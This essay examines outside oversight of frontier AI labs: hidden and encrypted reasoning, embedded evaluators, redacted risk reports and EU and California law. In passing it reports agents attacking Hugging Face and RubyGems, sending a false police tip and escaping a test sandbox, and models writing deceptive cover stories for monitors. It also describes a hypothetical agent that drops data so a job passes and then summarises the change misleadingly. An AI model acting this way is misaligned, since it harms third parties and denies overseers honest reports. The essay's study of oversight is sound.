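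Keeping a model internal prevents some harm. A criminal can't ask an unreleased model for attack code, and a developer can correct a fault before customers depend on the model. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

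The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's reply, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. An internal model may also have access to things that no customer would, such as the code and data used to train its successor. Keeping a model internal therefore protects the public from malicious customers, but does much less to protect anyone from the model itself.

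Restricting access also reduces the number of people who might notice a problem. Researchers can start testing a public model the day it comes out, and customers complain when it misbehaves. With an internal model, outsiders know mostly what the company chooses to disclose. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who worked from public documents. OpenAI reported publicly that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. METR, testing from inside, found that only 75% to 94% of traffic from the more powerful agents was eligible for monitoring. The two figures cover different traffic, so both could be right, but someone who had seen only the first would have thought the gap in monitoring was tiny.

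The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also found no publicly named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. One named role can approve temporary use before an audit is complete, but the public record doesn't show who can withdraw that approval. Someone inside each company may well have that power, but outsiders can't ask that person why a model is still running.

### Hidden and encrypted reasoning

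When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, the company showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and being able to monitor the original text. Anthropic and Google later adopted summaries too. A competitor could use the raw reasoning as a large set of worked solutions to help train a cheaper model. A summary can also leave out dangerous details.

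Some developers also send the model's reasoning to the customer in encrypted form. The customer's software stores the encrypted text and returns it with the next request, so the model can continue from where it stopped and the developer doesn't have to keep the customer's data on its own servers. But the customer can't read the text, and if the developer keeps no copy, nobody has a readable record unless the developer later decrypts the customer's copy.

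Suppose the repair agent reasons that it will drop the refund rows so that the job passes, but the summary reads "removed invalid rows". The engineer could recognise the mistake, but she doesn't see the reasoning that would have warned her, which belongs to the developer, a different company. The developer's monitor may read that reasoning, but it lacks the information that the accountants need those refunds.

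Researchers can no longer check whether summaries of a model's reasoning are accurate, or repeat a developer's measurements of monitorability on the reasoning text its monitors read. They can study open models that show all their reasoning, but what they find may not hold for the leading closed models. Regulators have to request the text or accept the developer's account of it.

Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story" for monitors. An outsider with the raw text could compare the story with the model's actions, but one with only a summary couldn't tell whether the model had written something false or the summariser had left something out.

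A developer could protect its model's reasoning from copying and still let customers investigate accidents. It might decrypt the record of one failed repair for the retailer, or for an investigator both sides trust, without publishing reasoning in bulk. A competitor would learn little from a single record about missing customer numbers.

### From black-box audits to embedded evaluators

Most early outside testers had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous audits need more, and they distinguished two other kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor study a model's weights and activations or train it further, which allows stronger attacks and better explanations of its behavior. "Outside-the-box" access to information such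 as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results helps an auditor decide what to test.

Apollo Research cites the paper in its own argument for placing evaluators inside companies. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm. Evaluators can't learn about these procedures by questioning the model.

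Developers have since shown that they can share more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to hosting "embedded" evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

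Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It started with METR, and six METR employees now work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

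OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16. Their terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Safety risks, with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
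| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
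| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, with raw reasoning from a handful of models; six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can also ask for delays. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out "responsible disclosure periods", which would give the company time to fix a weakness before an assessor describes it publicly. A short delay does the public little harm if OpenAI uses it to make the repair.

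Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can learn about problems in an internal-only model that Transluce may not describe to the public.

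Critics focused on what the assessors can't find out for themselves. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz quotes another rule, which bars Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

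An outside evaluator who has to request documents can ask only for those she knows exist. If she sees only a model's transcripts, she may miss an on-call engineer's reasons for letting a suspicious run continue, which are more likely to be in a chat message. Employees may also hesitate to report a problem to her if their employer hears about the conversation first.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Korbak knew what such access involves because he had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but he also had a dispute with OpenAI.

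Evaluators also depend on developers for money and resources. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs and workspace. In a larger arrangement, Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. An evaluator that gets much of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the evaluator has full access and the developer has no veto.

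### What redactions leave out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence readers can lose even when the evaluator sees a great deal. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rival developers from using its confidential details to speed up their own work.

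METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. Without this right, readers couldn't tell an evaluator who found little evidence from one who wasn't allowed to show it. But outsiders still can't weigh the redacted evidence themselves. METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert's reading would be especially useful.

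A small difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows what outsiders can miss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean a speedup of only 1.3 times.

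The difference could affect a judgement about safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. It also said that the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by then.

Greater access may lead to more redactions, since an evaluator who sees more secrets has more to leave out. An earlier METR review had weaker formal protections. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their work. It redacted nothing, but they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. A contract that bans vetoes is worth having, but it doesn't show how much evidence will reach the public.

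Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, makes a broader objection to relying on private assessments. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque expert judgement. A financial auditor can check a company's books against established rules. But research on losing control of AI has no settled methods, and AI companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Outside researchers need to see the evidence to work out what the rules should be.

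### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI, including hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it.

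Together, the two articles require legibility and a means of restriction. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They probably won't cover the retailer's repair agent. Article 13 serves the organisation using an AI system and gives outside researchers no right to examine the system.

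Separate rules apply to general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request a model's source code or access to the model through a programming interface. Until the high-risk rules apply, the Commission can therefore inspect a language model that a bank uses to assess loans, but the bank has no right under Article 13 to an explanation of how to interpret the model's output.

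The dispute is over whether these powers apply to a company's own tests. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI didn't set out to test its agents on Hugging Face, so the Commission might have to argue that a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when an agent reaches somebody else's servers. That argument is appealing, though the drafters were probably thinking of deliberate trials. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

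A similar uncertainty affects internal deployment. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. But the preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests that the Act's duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own research could try to use that passage to avoid those duties.

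California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so state officials get information that researchers and the public don't. Help Net Security notes that outsiders can't identify who at each company is responsible for the assessments or the quarterly summaries.

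### Accountability and the case for secrecy

*Suspicious Minds*, an essay by Winter and Cullen O'Keefe (2026), argues that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinize. The essay cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents from 2026: OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, one of Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies.

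The Hugging Face investigation supports the argument. If the agents had reasoned silently, investigators might have identified the stolen passwords and the servers involved, but not the agents' mistaken belief about a scorer. Knowing about that belief is important for preventing another attack and for judging whether OpenAI should have foreseen this one.

However, a court doesn't always need to know an agent's motive. It can hold a chemical company responsible for a leak without anyone explaining how the molecules behaved, and a legislature could likewise make AI developers liable for damage their agents cause. In such cases, records of what the developer knew and when may matter more than the model's reasoning. Winter's argument is stronger for negligence, where someone has to show what a careful developer would have noticed.

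Security is a serious reason to limit who sees such records. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models in March and systematically probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near-misses. Every additional evaluator with access to an unreleased model gives attackers another target. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename.

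METR's precautions also weaken the case for excluding outsiders altogether, because they show that a small group can examine a secret model without publishing its details. Secrecy is a different problem from unmonitorability, since a developer can show a regulator a secret record but can't show reasoning that the model never wrote down. Security is no reason for a developer to build a model that its own staff can't monitor.

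Restricted access and opacity can occur together. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes how classification already makes it hard for Congress and the courts to check national security decisions, and how opaque AI makes this worse. A review in Lawfare of Ashley Deeks's book on the subject adds that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Security clearance wouldn't help a lawyer understand a model that nobody can explain, even though it would let her read the files.

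The Oxford and SaferAI researchers propose publishing redacted or combined figures and giving the complete data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. This answers much of the security case, because exact attack methods and training details could stay with the auditor. It only partly answers Cotra, since outside researchers still couldn't examine the evidence. Giving each redaction an expiry date would help. A company might have good reason to hide how it trained its models in July 2026 from competitors that autumn. Two years later, those details would probably be much less useful to competitors, but researchers could still use them to check whether METR had read the evidence correctly.
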